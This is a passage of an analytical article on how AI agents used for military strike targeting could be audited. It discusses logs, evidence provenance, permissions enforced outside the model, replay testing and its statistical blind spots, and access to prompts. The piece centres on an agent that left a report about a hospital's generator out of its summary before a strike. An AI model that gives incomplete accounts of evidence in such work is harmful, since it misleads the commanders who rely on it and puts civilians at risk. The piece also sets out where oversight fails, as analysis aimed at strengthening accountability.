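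With a complete log, an investigator could trace a strike back through every search and message and find the report about the generator that the agent left out. Sahoo also proposes that agents record the source of each piece of evidence. If a sensor feed turned out to be false, operators could then find and reset every assessment that relied on it, more cleanly than a commander could get a dozen analysts to disregard a false report.

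Permissions can constrain an agent more reliably than orders. If the agent has no access to the launch system, it cannot send a fire command, whatever text it produces. Davidovic and Sahoo both want some limits of this kind, enforced by software outside the model so that the model does not interpret them. But the agent that left out the report about the generator needed only permission to read reports and write summaries, and it couldn't do its job without that permission. Permissions are therefore much better at preventing an unauthorized launch than at preventing errors in the list.

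Replay is the most promising of these tools. According to the court order, it is undisputed that a deployed Claude model does not change on its own. If the force has also kept the agent's memory and inputs, investigators can restore them, change the clinic's location by 300 metres and see whether the list changes. An inspector could test an agent on thousands of pairs of mission files overnight, compared with 20 pairs for human commanders.

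Replay can miss an error because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the agent wrongly lists a farm's diesel tank in 3% of runs. There is a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) that 20 replays would all miss this, and an investigator would need 99 replays to bring that chance below 5%. Changing a fact in the replay can also lead the agent to request something the log does not contain, such as footage from a drone that never flew. The investigator would have to invent the footage, and the result would partly depend on what they invented.

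Investigators also need the model that made the decisions they are examining. Hegseth wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. Anthropic cannot update a Claude model as it would ordinary software and has to train a complete replacement. A force that did not archive the old model could not replay that model's decisions.

Davidovic doubts that people could oversee such agents, even after the fact, without another AI system, given the volume of data. This is plausible when investigators are searching thousands of strikes for a pattern, but less convincing for a single disputed strike, where they have to trace only one entry back to its sources.

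The larger obstacle is access, because the Pentagon holds the prompts and decides who sees them. The CCW expert group dropped traceability from its final report, so no international commitment obliges a state to keep such a log or show it to anyone. A state that kept good records could audit its agents better than it can audit its officers without giving outsiders anything to check.

The timing of human review also matters. An investigator who finds the generator report the next morning can have the agent corrected before it draws up another list. To keep the hospital's power on that night, someone would have had to look for the report before the major approved the strike.
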